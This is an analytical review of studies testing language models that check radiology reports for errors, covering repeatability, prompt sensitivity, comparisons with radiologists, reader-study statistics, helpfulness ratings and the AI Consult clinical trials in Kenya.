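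Differences between small groups can also arise by chance. In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 flagged 14.1% of 638 reports, but the share ranged from 4.8% for one radiologist to 27.5% for another. At least 14 radiologists wrote these reports, an average of no more than about 45 each. If they all had the same underlying rate, chance alone would typically spread their results from about 5% to 23%. Even a real difference might reflect a writing style that triggers false alarms.

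### Spine reports and a second hospital

The Kunming study, *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, was large enough to avoid most of these problems. Qwen3's overall accuracy was 0.99, but its precision was 1.00 for formatting errors and only 0.75 for contradictions between findings and impression, which are among the errors a doctor would most want it to flag correctly. Recall varied less, at 1.00 for formatting errors and 0.93 for contradictions.

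Qwen3 made mistakes on 0.3% of the labels for head reports, 0.5% for chest reports and 2.2% for spine reports. Because errors in reports are rare, even a small percentage of false alarms can lower PPV substantially. If 4.6% of reports in each region contained an error and all of Qwen3's mistakes were false alarms, PPV would be about 94% for the head and 68% for the spine.

Something other than the spine itself may make spine reports difficult. Subtracting the published counts for CT and MRI from the spine total leaves 3 mistakes in 776 labels for spine X-rays, or 0.4%, compared with 2.0% for spine CT and 2.5% for spine MRI. The researchers attribute the mistakes to long descriptions of wear and tear and its many near-synonyms, such as "osteophyte" and "spur". Spine reports account for nearly half of the mistakes on MRI reports, though they supplied less than a quarter of the labels.

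At a second hospital, with 44,839 reports, Qwen3's accuracy rounded to 1.00, slightly higher than at the first, but its balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.94 (interval 0.92 to 0.95). The two measures can move in opposite directions because accuracy depends mostly on the reports without errors, while balanced accuracy gives each label equal weight. If balanced accuracy is the average recall over the five error types and "no error", as is usual, the average share of errors of each type that Qwen3 missed or misclassified rose from about 2% to about 7%.

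Spine reports again had the lowest average F1, at 0.84, compared with 0.97 for chest reports. Finding this weakness at two hospitals is much stronger evidence than picking it out of a single table.

However, the second hospital was a fairly weak test of whether the result holds at other sites. Its reports came from new patients and new authors, but both hospitals belong to Kunming Medical University. The same two radiologists also labelled the reports at both, so the test didn't check whether the result holds when other readers decide what counts as an error.

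Shen and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 on reports from two other hospitals, where it found 95% of 60 errors, compared with 84% at their own hospital. But the faulty reports from the other hospitals had failed quality control, whereas the errors at their own hospital were planted, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the site from that of the kind of error.

On 800 ordinary emergency reports, the model's PPV was 56.5%, compared with 91.5% in the test with planted errors. Most of the drop comes from the larger share of error-free reports among the ordinary ones. If every false alarm fell on an error-free report, the model wrongly flagged 10% of error-free reports in the test and about 13% in practice.

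### Running the same report twice

A language model can agree with experts and still give different answers when asked the same question again. Yang, Meng and Shen (2026) argue in *Separating LLM repeatability from expert concordance in radiomics quality assessment* that researchers should measure repeatability and agreement with experts separately. Verdone and colleagues report no repeat runs, and neither does the main text of the Kunming study.

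The best evidence on whether error counts stay the same across runs comes from Corbière and colleagues, who reran their checker, RadMatch, at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next word every time. RadMatch compares one report with another, a task close to proofreading but not the same. It gave the same number of errors in every run for 99.5% of the pairs in two collections, but for only 76% in a third, which consisted of body CT reports. The average count changed by at most 0.03 errors per report, so a study that published only the average would have missed the changes in individual reports.

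Changing the hardware or the number of simultaneous requests altered the count for 7%, 13% and 26% of the pairs. The score from CRIMSON, a similar tool that runs on GPT-5.2, changed more often, for 38%, 50% and 81% of the pairs.

Repeatability also varies with the task. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and DeepSeek-R1 in BI-RADS Category 4* asked each model the same question about each mammography report three times. Fleiss' kappa across the runs was 0.85 for GPT-4o, 0.82 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.73 for Claude 3 Opus.

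Models have been less consistent across runs when reading images. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), the average kappa over three runs ranged from 0.64 for GPT-5 to about zero for Claude Opus 4.1. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, kappa over five runs was 0.49 for ChatGPT 5.2 and 0.24 for Gemini 3 Pro. Kappa among five emergency specialists was 0.40, so Gemini's runs agreed with each other less than the specialists did, although the intervals overlap.

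The choice of statistic also affects how consistent repeated runs appear. *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting* found that three runs were identical for 81% of structured reports with DeepSeek-R1 and 84% with GPT-4, yet the kappas were only 0.138 and −0.005. The researchers attribute the low kappas to nearly all the outputs falling into one category, and they consider the raw percentages more meaningful. That may be right for their purpose, but a kappa near zero also means that the runs hardly agreed on which reports were the exceptions. In proofreading, the exceptions are the reports that the model flags as containing errors.

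Positive agreement shows more plainly than overall agreement how much a model's flags change between runs. Suppose a model flags 50 of 1,000 reports in each of two runs, and 30 of the flagged reports are the same. The two runs match on 96% of reports, but positive agreement is 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%. Two in five flags from the first run disappear in the second, and a radiologist who sees only the first run can't tell which ones.

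### Rewording the prompt

Warr and colleagues tried 12 prompts on the same PET/CT reports. Some added a role or examples, and others only changed the order or wording of the question.

| Model | Errors found | Sound reports flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59% to 97% | 3% to 71% | 63% to 82% |
| Qwen3 32B | 77% to 91% | 8% to 35% | 77% to 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% to 94% | 7% to 39% | 77% to 84% |

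Across prompts, balanced accuracy stayed within seven points for Qwen3 and Llama, but the share of sound reports they flagged varied by a factor of four to six. If one report in a hundred contained an error, about 10% of the reports Llama flagged would contain one with its most cautious prompt, and about 2% with its least cautious.

Some of these effects were hard to predict. Swapping the order of the two possible answers greatly increased Gemma's false alarm rate and raised Qwen3's from 14.7% to 35.2%, but lowered Llama's from 28.0% to 25.0%. Telling the models that they were radiologists checking a cancer scan report made all three raise more false alarms.

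A researcher who tries several prompts and reports the best one is making multiple comparisons, as in a search through subgroups. Omar and colleagues found 24 extra passes when they used the best prompting method for each model, and this selection may explain part of the gain. The fair procedure is to choose the prompt on one set of reports and test it on another. Repeating the test with a few rewordings that keep the prompt's meaning then shows how much the result depends on the exact words.

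### Replacing the model

When a model is updated, hospitals also have to ask whether earlier test results still hold. Shen and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 the same 200 reports with the same prompt. DeepSeek-V3 found 47 of the 127 planted errors and DeepSeek-R1 found 65, a difference that was not significant after correction (p = 0.09). These are separate models rather than versions of one, but a hospital that switched from one to the other would face the same question.

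R1 found 18 more errors than V3, but this net gain doesn't show whether R1 missed any that V3 found. R1 may have found everything V3 did and 18 errors more, or it may have missed 20 of the errors V3 found and found 38 others. In the second case, doctors who had learned which errors V3 catches would rely on R1 to catch some that it misses.

Before switching to a new version of a model, a hospital can check whether it behaves differently by running both versions several times on a fixed set of a few hundred labelled reports, including some without errors. It should list, by type, the errors that only one version catches and the false alarms that only one version raises, then compare these differences with the variation between repeat runs of the old version. If the old version changes 5% of its answers from one run to the next, a 5% difference between versions is no evidence that the new one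 behaves differently.

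## Whether a test against radiologists reflects radiologists at work

When researchers report that a model matches radiologists, they have usually compared it with a few radiologists doing an unusual task. The radiologists read reports without images or patient history, and errors are far more common than at work. They often have to sort the errors into unfamiliar categories, and no patient is harmed if they miss one. Three Chinese studies from 2026 made such comparisons, and their radiologists' scores differed widely.

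| | Kunming | Guangzhou | Wenzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports, and how many had an error | 300, all 300 | 100, of which 50 | 200, of which 100 |
| Errors | 335 real | 64 planted | 120 real |
| Radiologists | 3 | 12, in two groups | 4 |
| Radiologists' scores | 45% to 67% | 36% to 94% | 76% to 82% |
| Best model | Qwen3, 96% | DeepSeek-R1, 61% and 84% | DeepSeek-R1, 83% |

### Three hundred faulty reports in Kunming

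The model's lead was largest in the Kunming study, *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*. The researchers drew 100 X-ray, 100 CT and 100 MRI reports from those in which two senior radiologists had confirmed an error. Three radiologists with 10, 6 and 3 years of experience looked for the errors and assigned each to one of five categories. They found and correctly classified 223, 178 and 152 of the 335 errors, respectively, and Qwen3 did so for 320.

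If a radiologist noticed an error but put it in the wrong category, it counted as missed. The radiologists had learned the categories from definitions, examples and a practice session with five reports. Some definitions are not obvious. For instance, a diagnosis in the impression counts as an "omission" if nothing in the findings supports it, though a radiologist might well call it an inconsistency.

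The article's main comparison uses the stricter score, and the plain detection rates appear only in its supplementary tables. The two scores can differ a lot. In the test by Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, GPT-4.1 detected 66.5% of errors, but its score fell to 48.2% when it also had to name the right type. If the Kunming radiologists misclassified the same share of the errors they detected, they noticed about 92%, 73% and 63% of the errors. They probably misclassified a smaller share, because the two senior radiologists seldom disagreed about categories (kappas of 0.82 to 0.98).

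Every report in the test contained an error, so the test could not measure how often correct reports would be flagged. The radiologist who found the fewest errors may have been less skilled than the others, or just less willing to flag reports. Qwen3's specificity comes from the full cohort of 95,582 reports, which these three radiologists did not check.

The choice of reports may also have put the radiologists at a disadvantage. In that hospital, doctors with one to seven years of experience draft the reports, and senior doctors with at least eight years review them. If the researchers exported the reviewed versions, as seems likely, the test included only errors that ordinary review had missed. Such errors would be hard for people to find, but not necessarily for a model.

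Only one of the three radiologists had the eight years of experience that the hospital expects of a reviewer. The article's discussion nevertheless says Qwen3 had higher recall than "senior radiologists". Its abstract refers more carefully to "the participating radiologists".

The researchers argue that nobody needed the images, because the five categories cover only errors visible in the text. They list the missing images and history as a limitation and do not extend the result to routine review. This is a fair answer if the question is who checks text better. But Qwen3 normally checks text alone, whereas a radiologist with a doubt would normally open the scan.

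### Twelve radiologists in Guangzhou

Shen and colleagues compared six radiologists with DeepSeek-R1 given a plain prompt, and another six with DeepSeek-R1 given a prompt with examples. Each group of six had two radiologists of each grade. The table gives the average for each pair, calculated from the published counts.

| | First group, plain prompt | Second group, prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|
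| Senior radiologists | 73% | 89% |
| Attendings | 67% | 70% |
| Residents | 38% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 84% |

The second group did better at every grade. Shen and colleagues describe its task as a simulation of the workflow with examples, so these radiologists may have seen the examples too. If so, people also benefit from learning what the testers count as an error. But the groups contained different people, so the second may have had better readers.

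Shen and colleagues call this part of their study a stress test and say they deliberately raised the share of faulty reports to get a precise comparison from a small set. They also suggest that the radiologists may have tried harder because they knew they were being observed (the Hawthorne effect). If so, DeepSeek-R1's lead over the residents would be larger in routine practice.

That is possible, but other features of the test could have had the opposite effect. The radiologists spent between 3 and 5.5 hours reading 100 reports on a survey website, with no images and no patient waiting. Shen and colleagues list the missing images, the length of the reports and instructions written to suit a model as possible influences.

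The high share of faulty reports probably helped the radiologists. In visual search experiments, people miss more targets when targets are rare, and most reports at work contain no error. The rarity of errors cannot have this effect on a model that reads each report in a separate session. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists three features of a good reader study: cases from the patients the test is meant for, readers typical of those who would do the work, and readers who do not know how common the abnormality is. The third is hard to achieve when half the reports contain errors, because readers who find them soon have a good idea how common they are.

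The study compared the model with radiologists on the artificial test, but not on the 800 ordinary emergency reports. There, two senior radiologists only judged the model's flags, confirming 117 of 207. Shen and colleagues treat 117 out of 800, or 14.6%, as the error rate, but this figure counts only errors that the model found.

### Eight readers in Wenzhou

Zhou and colleagues used errors that radiologists had made in routine work and the hospital had later corrected. They removed reports whose errors could only be verified on the images, reports revised because of a misdiagnosis, and controversial cases. After all exclusions, 1,363 of the 4,480 reports remained. The test therefore included only errors that someone had already caught and that a reader could confirm from the text.

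This may be why the radiologists did so much better than in Kunming. The two senior radiologists found 76% and 80% of the errors and the two juniors found 78% and 82%, so experience made no visible difference. Two doctors from other specialties found 65% and 67%, which was lower than any radiologist in this test but about the same as the best radiologist in Kunming, who was also the most experienced. Two people who were not doctors found 46% and 30%.

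DeepSeek-R1 found about as many errors as the radiologists. Its false-alarm rate was 3%, compared with 0% for senior radiologists and 1% for juniors, but these differences were not significant with so few error-free reports.

The answer key may also have favored DeepSeek-R1. A junior radiologist marked the errors first, then language models including DeepSeek-R1 searched for more, and a senior radiologist made the final decision. Zhou and colleagues stress that the senior radiologist could reject any suggestion. Even so, the key could include errors that only DeepSeek-R1 found, and it would usually omit errors that both DeepSeek-R1 and the junior radiologist missed.

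### Whether planted errors predict results on real ones

Zhou and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 on 148 errors planted in English reports. It found 94% of these, compared with 83% of the real errors in Chinese reports. About half of this gap comes from the mix of errors. Omissions, which DeepSeek-R1 often missed, made up 27% of the real errors but only 10% of the planted ones. If it had found each type of real error at the same rate as the planted ones, it would have found 88% of the real errors. The rest of the gap could come from the language, chance or the difference between planted and real errors.

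In the study by Shen and colleagues, the difference was reversed. DeepSeek-R1 found 84% of the planted errors but 95% of the real ones from two other hospitals. Three other radiologists also looked for those real errors. The attending found 72% and the resident 62%, both significantly fewer than the model, but the model did not find significantly more than the senior radiologist. So a score on planted errors can overestimate or underestimate how well a model finds real ones.

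The results by error type carry over somewhat better. DeepSeek-R1 was worst at finding added words in both Guangzhou and Wenzhou, even though one set of errors was planted and the other real. It found 4 of 8 in Guangzhou and 10 of 19 in Wenzhou, where the best radiologists found 17. These are small numbers, but a department using DeepSeek-R1 would have reason to check for added words itself.

DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o in both cities, but the other two models changed order. DeepSeek-V3 was slightly ahead of GPT-4o on the planted errors (37% against 33%) but well behind on the real ones (67% against 76%). The prompts differed too, so the type of error may not explain the change.

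A model trained on artificial errors can look more consistent across error types than it is. The specially trained Llama model in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* had an F1 between 0.75 and 0.83 for each of four error types on the test set. On real reports, both radiologists confirmed 84% of the transcription errors that it and GPT-4 had flagged, but only 24% of the negation errors. These percentages are positive predictive values, which aren't directly comparable with F1, but the F1 scores gave no reason to expect such a wide gap.

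Planting an error can also leave traces that reveal it. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* tests whether a model compares a report with evidence from the image. The first version of the test inserted errors into the text, and a model that saw only the report did well. The second version left the reports unaltered and paired each with image scores from two other patients, one set consistent with the report and one not. A model that ignored either the report or the scores could get only half of these pairs right.

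Planted errors are therefore useful for finding a model's weaknesses, but they don't reliably predict what share of real errors it will find or how much better it will do than radiologists.

### Treating readers and reports as samples

A researcher who tests three radiologists usually wants to learn about radiologists in general. *Reader Study Designs and Analysis* (Gallas, 2022), a tutorial from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the standard method, multi-reader multi-case analysis. This method treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations. It also accounts for the way a hard report lowers several scores at once, because everyone reads the same cases.

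The Kunming results show why this matters. The three radiologists together correctly classified 553 errors in 1,005 attempts, or 55%. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be 52% to 58%. But the attempts came from only three people, whose scores had a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points. For the average of all similar radiologists, the interval is

55 ± 4.30 × 10.7 / √3, or about 28% to 82%.

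The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three scores give a poor estimate of how much radiologists vary. With the same spread, the margin of 27 points would shrink to 11 with six radiologists and 8 with ten.

Qwen3's 96% is still outside the interval. *Standalone CAD vs. Radiologists*, a textbook chapter on computer-aided detection (CAD), suggests subtracting each radiologist's score from the machine's and checking whether the average difference could be zero. Here the differences are 29, 42 and 50 points, and a simple t-test gives p = 0.02, compared with the published p < 0.001. Qwen3's lead over the average radiologist is probably real, but it could be anywhere from 14 to 67 points. The range for one further radiologist's score includes Qwen3's, so the data cannot rule out that this radiologist would do just as well.

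This calculation treats the reports as fixed, while the chapter's full method also allows for the choice of cases. In Kunming, the choice of cases matters less than the choice of radiologists, since with 335 errors it moves each radiologist's score by only about five points either way. More radiologists would therefore have helped most there. In Wenzhou, more reports would have helped most, because the four radiologists had similar scores but there were only 120 errors, and DeepSeek-R1's interval ran from 76% to 89%.

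Adding reports cannot easily make up for too few readers. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) work through a comparison of two types of MRI for finding tears in the aorta. A study would need 170 patients with six readers, or 213 with five, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

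Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed, which requires far fewer cases but limits the conclusion to those readers. By that standard, the Kunming contest supports a claim only about three radiologists in one department. Even a larger group from the same department would share its training and habits.

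Imaging studies usually use 4 to 10 radiologists, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that the FDA required multi-reader multi-case studies before approving new imaging methods. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a 2026 study, treated both readers and cases as samples. None of the three Chinese proofreading studies reports doing this. Zhou and colleagues, for example, treated each error as an independent observation.

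### Which radiologists to compare the model with

A claim that a model is as good as a typical radiologist should be tested against the average radiologist. That average has to account for false alarms, and averaging sensitivity and specificity separately can make radiologists look worse than they are. In an invented example, two equally skilled readers differ only in how readily they flag a report. One finds 49% of errors and flags 1% of sound reports, and the other finds 90% and flags 15%. Their average is about 69% and 8%. But under the usual statistical assumptions, a reader of the same skill who flagged 8% of sound reports would find about 81% of errors. A model that found 75% of errors while flagging 8% of sound reports would beat the average despite being less skilled than either reader.

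*Docs are ROCs* (2020) shows this with published data on radiologists reading mammograms. Only a few of the readers did worse than the supposed average. The paper recommends fitting a curve through the readers' results to show the sensitivity to expect at each false-alarm rate. A contest without error-free reports, such as Kunming's, can't be used to fit this curve because it has no false-alarm rates.

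To claim without qualification that a model outperforms radiologists, a researcher needs to compare it with the best reader. In Guangzhou, one senior radiologist found 60 of the 64 errors, six more than DeepSeek-R1 found when given examples, and raised fewer false alarms. But the top scorer in a small group is partly lucky, so a researcher should choose the expert beforehand or test the top scorer again on new reports.

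A hospital that wants to replace its second reader with a model should compare the model with its usual double reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* describes such a comparison for older software that reads images. Single readers had an average sensitivity of 64%, which rose to 68% with the software and to 73% with a second human reader.

Two proofreaders can also catch many more errors together than either would alone. In the first Guangzhou group, two attendings found 44 and 42 of the 64 errors, with a kappa of only 0.02 between them. If that kappa describes which errors they caught, they worked almost independently, and together they would have found about 89%, more than DeepSeek-R1 in either version. They would also have raised false alarms on up to 15% of reports.

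A hospital that would keep double reading and add a model afterwards needs to know how many errors the model finds in reports that have already passed review. The full Kunming cohort may provide this evidence. If its reports were the reviewed versions, 4.6% still contained an error after a junior and a senior reader had checked them, and Qwen3 flagged nearly all of those. That would be better evidence for using the model than the test in which it outperformed three radiologists.

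### What reporting guidelines ask for

STARD-AI, published in 2025, is one of three guidelines that cover different parts of such a study. It extends a long-established checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Researchers have to explain how they selected the cases, what information the readers had and how they set the reference standard. They also have to cross-tabulate the test results against that standard and describe the AI system and its data. The Kunming researchers say they followed STARD-AI, but their main text gives the cross-tabulation only as percentages.

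MI-CLEAR-LLM lists the minimum details that studies of language model accuracy in healthcare should report. They include the exact model version, the dates of use, the full wording of the prompts, and how the researchers developed them. Researchers should also report how they handled answers that varied between runs, and whether the test data were independent of the data used to train the model or tune the prompt. This last item matters for the Wenzhou study because Zhou and colleagues refined their prompt on 100 reports from their main test set. They compared the model with human readers on a separate set, so the tuning did not affect that comparison directly.

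The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), from 2011, apply when the result is a measure of agreement. Researchers following them should describe the populations of readers and cases, explain how they chose both and how many of each they needed, state whether the readers worked independently, and give the uncertainty of every coefficient. For a panel of radiologists, this means reporting their experience and where they trained, and justifying the panel's size.

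All three guidelines cover how researchers describe a study but leave its design largely open. Researchers could follow every item and still test three colleagues on 300 reports that all contain an error, as long as they reported doing so.

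## Whether readers' approval shows that the feedback helps

A flag usually comes with an explanation, and a resident may learn more from the explanation than from the flag. Detection rates and agreement statistics don't cover these explanations, so researchers often ask readers whether the feedback was helpful. Readers usually say yes, but they can approve of feedback that is wrong or that makes no difference to the patient.

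### The "helpful" ratings in New York

Verdone and colleagues also had their eight readers mark each of GPT-4o's answers, with its explanation, as helpful or not helpful. Of the 2,400 ratings, 86.8% were "helpful".

| Error type | Attendings | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent findings | 87.75% | 89.75% |
| Inconsistent descriptions | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Inconsistent diagnoses | 87.0% | 92.0% |

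The abstract gives 89.8%, 83.0% and 92.0% without stating that these figures are for residents only. Across all eight readers, the figures are 88.8%, 82.3% and 89.5%. The difference is small, but attendings are better able to judge whether feedback is correct. Verdone and colleagues suggest that the explanations especially benefit less experienced readers. Residents may also be less likely to notice a wrong explanation, and either could lead them to rate feedback as "helpful".

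Two thirds of the ratings were for answers in which GPT-4o found nothing wrong. A program that never flagged anything would have matched the attendings on 85% of diagnoses. If attendings called an answer helpful whenever they agreed with it, that program would have scored almost as high as GPT-4o's 87%.

The readers seem to have rated the feedback largely by whether they agreed with it. We can use the published alphas and flag rates to estimate how often GPT-4o contradicted an individual attending, out of 400 judgements for each type of error.

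| Error type | Answers that contradicted the attending (estimate) | Answers the attending called unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent findings | 44 | 49 |
| Inconsistent descriptions | 101 | 74 |
| Inconsistent diagnoses | 52 | 52 |

For findings and diagnoses, the two numbers are so close that "helpful" may have meant little more than "I agree". For descriptions, attendings rated at least about 27 answers as helpful even though those answers contradicted their own. Some attendings may have changed their minds, and others may have seen the difference as a matter of taste.

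The comments also suggest that readers gave low ratings because GPT-4o disagreed with them. Of the 311 comments, 266 accompanied "unhelpful" ratings, and in 228 of those cases GPT-4o had disagreed with the reader. Only 45 comments accompanied the 2,084 "helpful" ratings, so they provide little evidence of what readers liked.

Verdone and colleagues sorted the comments directly about GPT-4o by theme. In 63.8%, the reader said the answer was wrong. In another 21.7%, the reader said GPT-4o had confused two types of error, for example by reporting a missing finding when the attending had only described the same cyst differently. In the rest, readers complained that it focused too much on style (10.1%) or raised clinically irrelevant points (4.3%).

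In two comments, readers accepted GPT-4o's verdict but rejected its reasoning. One objected that GPT-4o had called one term more specific than another when the two were separate categories. A resident who believed that explanation would correct one report but might then make mistakes in others because of it. In two other comments, readers admitted their own mistakes, one writing "that is true I misread." Both kinds of case may have been more common, because the form had only one question about helpfulness and readers could mention such details only in an optional comment.

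### Explanations scored out of five

In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, the Kunming study, three radiologists scored Qwen3's explanations of the errors in 300 faulty reports. They used a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") and did not know where the explanations came from. The mean score was 4.57 overall, 4.63 for factual errors, and 4.49 for omissions and contradictions. The lowest mean was 4.40, for omissions and contradictions in MRI reports.

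The raters did not approve of every explanation. Their scores had a mean of 4.57 and a standard deviation of 0.86, so at least 4% of the explanations must have scored below 4.

The radiologists also agreed well on the scores. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the explanations rather than from the raters or chance, was above 0.89. It was equally high when the radiologists scored 90 of the reports again about four months later. The scores therefore reflect something stable about the explanations, and the radiologists largely agreed on which ones were weak.

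The three radiologists who rated the explanations could agree on a score and still be wrong, for example because they share a liking for confident, well-organised text. They had also found and correctly classified only 45% to 67% of the errors in the same reports, so each of them was often judging an explanation of an error that they had missed or put in the wrong category. Because every report contained a confirmed error, they would have seen few explanations of false alarms, which are the ones most likely to do harm if they are persuasive.

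### How a model's answer sways the person judging it

People who see an answer before they judge a case tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to adopt a machine's advice without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models' fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible, so they may strengthen both biases.

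*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two relevant experiments. In one, explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. In the other, systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

The New York readers had to commit to their own answers before reading GPT-4o's explanation, which protects the agreement figures from its influence. The helpfulness ratings lack this protection because the readers gave them afterwards, knowing that a model had written the explanation.

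*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how often wrong advice changes a correct judgement. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These changes corrected 29 wrong judgements and overturned 38 correct ones (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not change that rate, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

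*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial that found much less harm. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and only 12 of these (0.2% of all observations) met the strict definition of adopting a wrong AI answer. The main reason the overall harm was low is that the AI was wrong in only 120 observations. If all 12 cases came from those 120, the pathologists adopted about one in ten of the AI's wrong answers.

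Proofreading models are often wrong when they raise a flag. The three-step pipeline that Kim and colleagues tested raised 14 true flags and 74 false ones. If radiologists accepted one false flag in ten, they would add about seven errors to the reports and correct at most 14. The real acceptance rate could be quite different, since a contradiction between two sentences is easier to check than a tissue sample. Still, a tool can make its users more accurate on average and also mislead them, according to the title of a web-based reader study in dermatology, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026).

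### Ratings that could come out badly

A rating is informative only if bad feedback would have received a lower one. Researchers can check this most directly by mixing in feedback they know to be false, such as an explanation that misstates a BI-RADS rule. Suppose readers call 87% of a model's real explanations helpful. That is very weak evidence if they also call 80% of the false ones helpful, but good evidence if they call only 10% of them helpful. The test should use stored reports so that no patient is affected. Readers who know that some of the feedback is false will be more suspicious than they would be at work, so the result probably understates how easily they are misled.

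Researchers can also split the question about helpfulness into three, asking readers whether the report contains the error, whether the explanation gives the right reason, and whether they would change the report. If readers answer the first question before and after they see the feedback, researchers can compare the answers with the reference standard to count how many the feedback corrected and how many it made wrong.

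Hiding the source helps too, for instance by mixing the model's explanations with ones attendings wrote in the same format, though raters may still guess the source. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), physicians compared care plans that health workers had written with and without a model's feedback. The physicians guessed which plan was which somewhat better than chance, and they tended to prefer the plan they believed the model had improved. The researchers had recorded the guesses, so they could check whether this affected the result, and found that it hardly did. The physicians also judged whichever plan they read first more harshly, which is a reason to randomise the order.

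Even the rating form can discourage criticism. The health workers in that study reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, but 56% of the workers said in a final survey that its feedback had contained errors. To report an error during a visit, they had to write an explanation, which busy workers may have avoided.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Better ratings still measure opinions, so researchers have to compare clinicians who receive feedback with clinicians who do not to find out whether it improves care. The largest such comparisons come from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. As an officer types visit notes, a tool called AI Consult sends them to GPT-4o to check for mistakes. The officer sees a green, yellow or red signal, and has to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

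Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda had given the tool to about half of the clinical officers, chosen at random. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had it, rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Fleiss' kappa between two physicians |
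|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) | 0.26 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) | 0.22 |

The physicians agreed poorly on which visits contained an error, despite training and shared examples. Random mistakes by raters usually make a real difference look smaller, so poor agreement alone is no reason to dismiss the reductions. A shared preference for fuller notes is a greater concern, because the physicians saw only the written record and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 without it). The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians rated the notes and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenAI, acknowledge that a model may favour notes that another model has already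 checked.

In the first two weeks, officers gave a thumbs-up to about 87% of the replies they rated. But at that stage, officers who could see the alerts finished visits with an unresolved red alert about as often as officers whose alerts were hidden (35% to 40% of visits). The reduction in treatment errors over the first month was 4%, which could easily be chance. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% only after Penda had made the tool faster and more reliable, coached the officers and shown them how they compared with their colleagues. In the final survey, all 36 officers who responded said that AI Consult had improved their care, but 21 others with access to it did not respond.

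Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. When called about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better (p = 0.23). Fewer than 40% of patients answered the call. Patients' approval can also mislead. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%).

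A randomised trial of the tool followed at 16 Penda clinics in 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned hospital referral or a missed diagnosis. Two physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each possible failure independently, and a third decided any disagreement they could not settle by discussion.

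Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reverses the direction because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the other. The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit.

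Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the records preferred those from the AI group. These records had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The headline of NIHR Birmingham BRC's news release about the trial, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), reflects these ratings, not the main outcome.

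The trial also suggests that good feedback may fail to help patients because clinicians ignore it. At Penda, this seems to have been a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But the officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The reviewers considered 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified.

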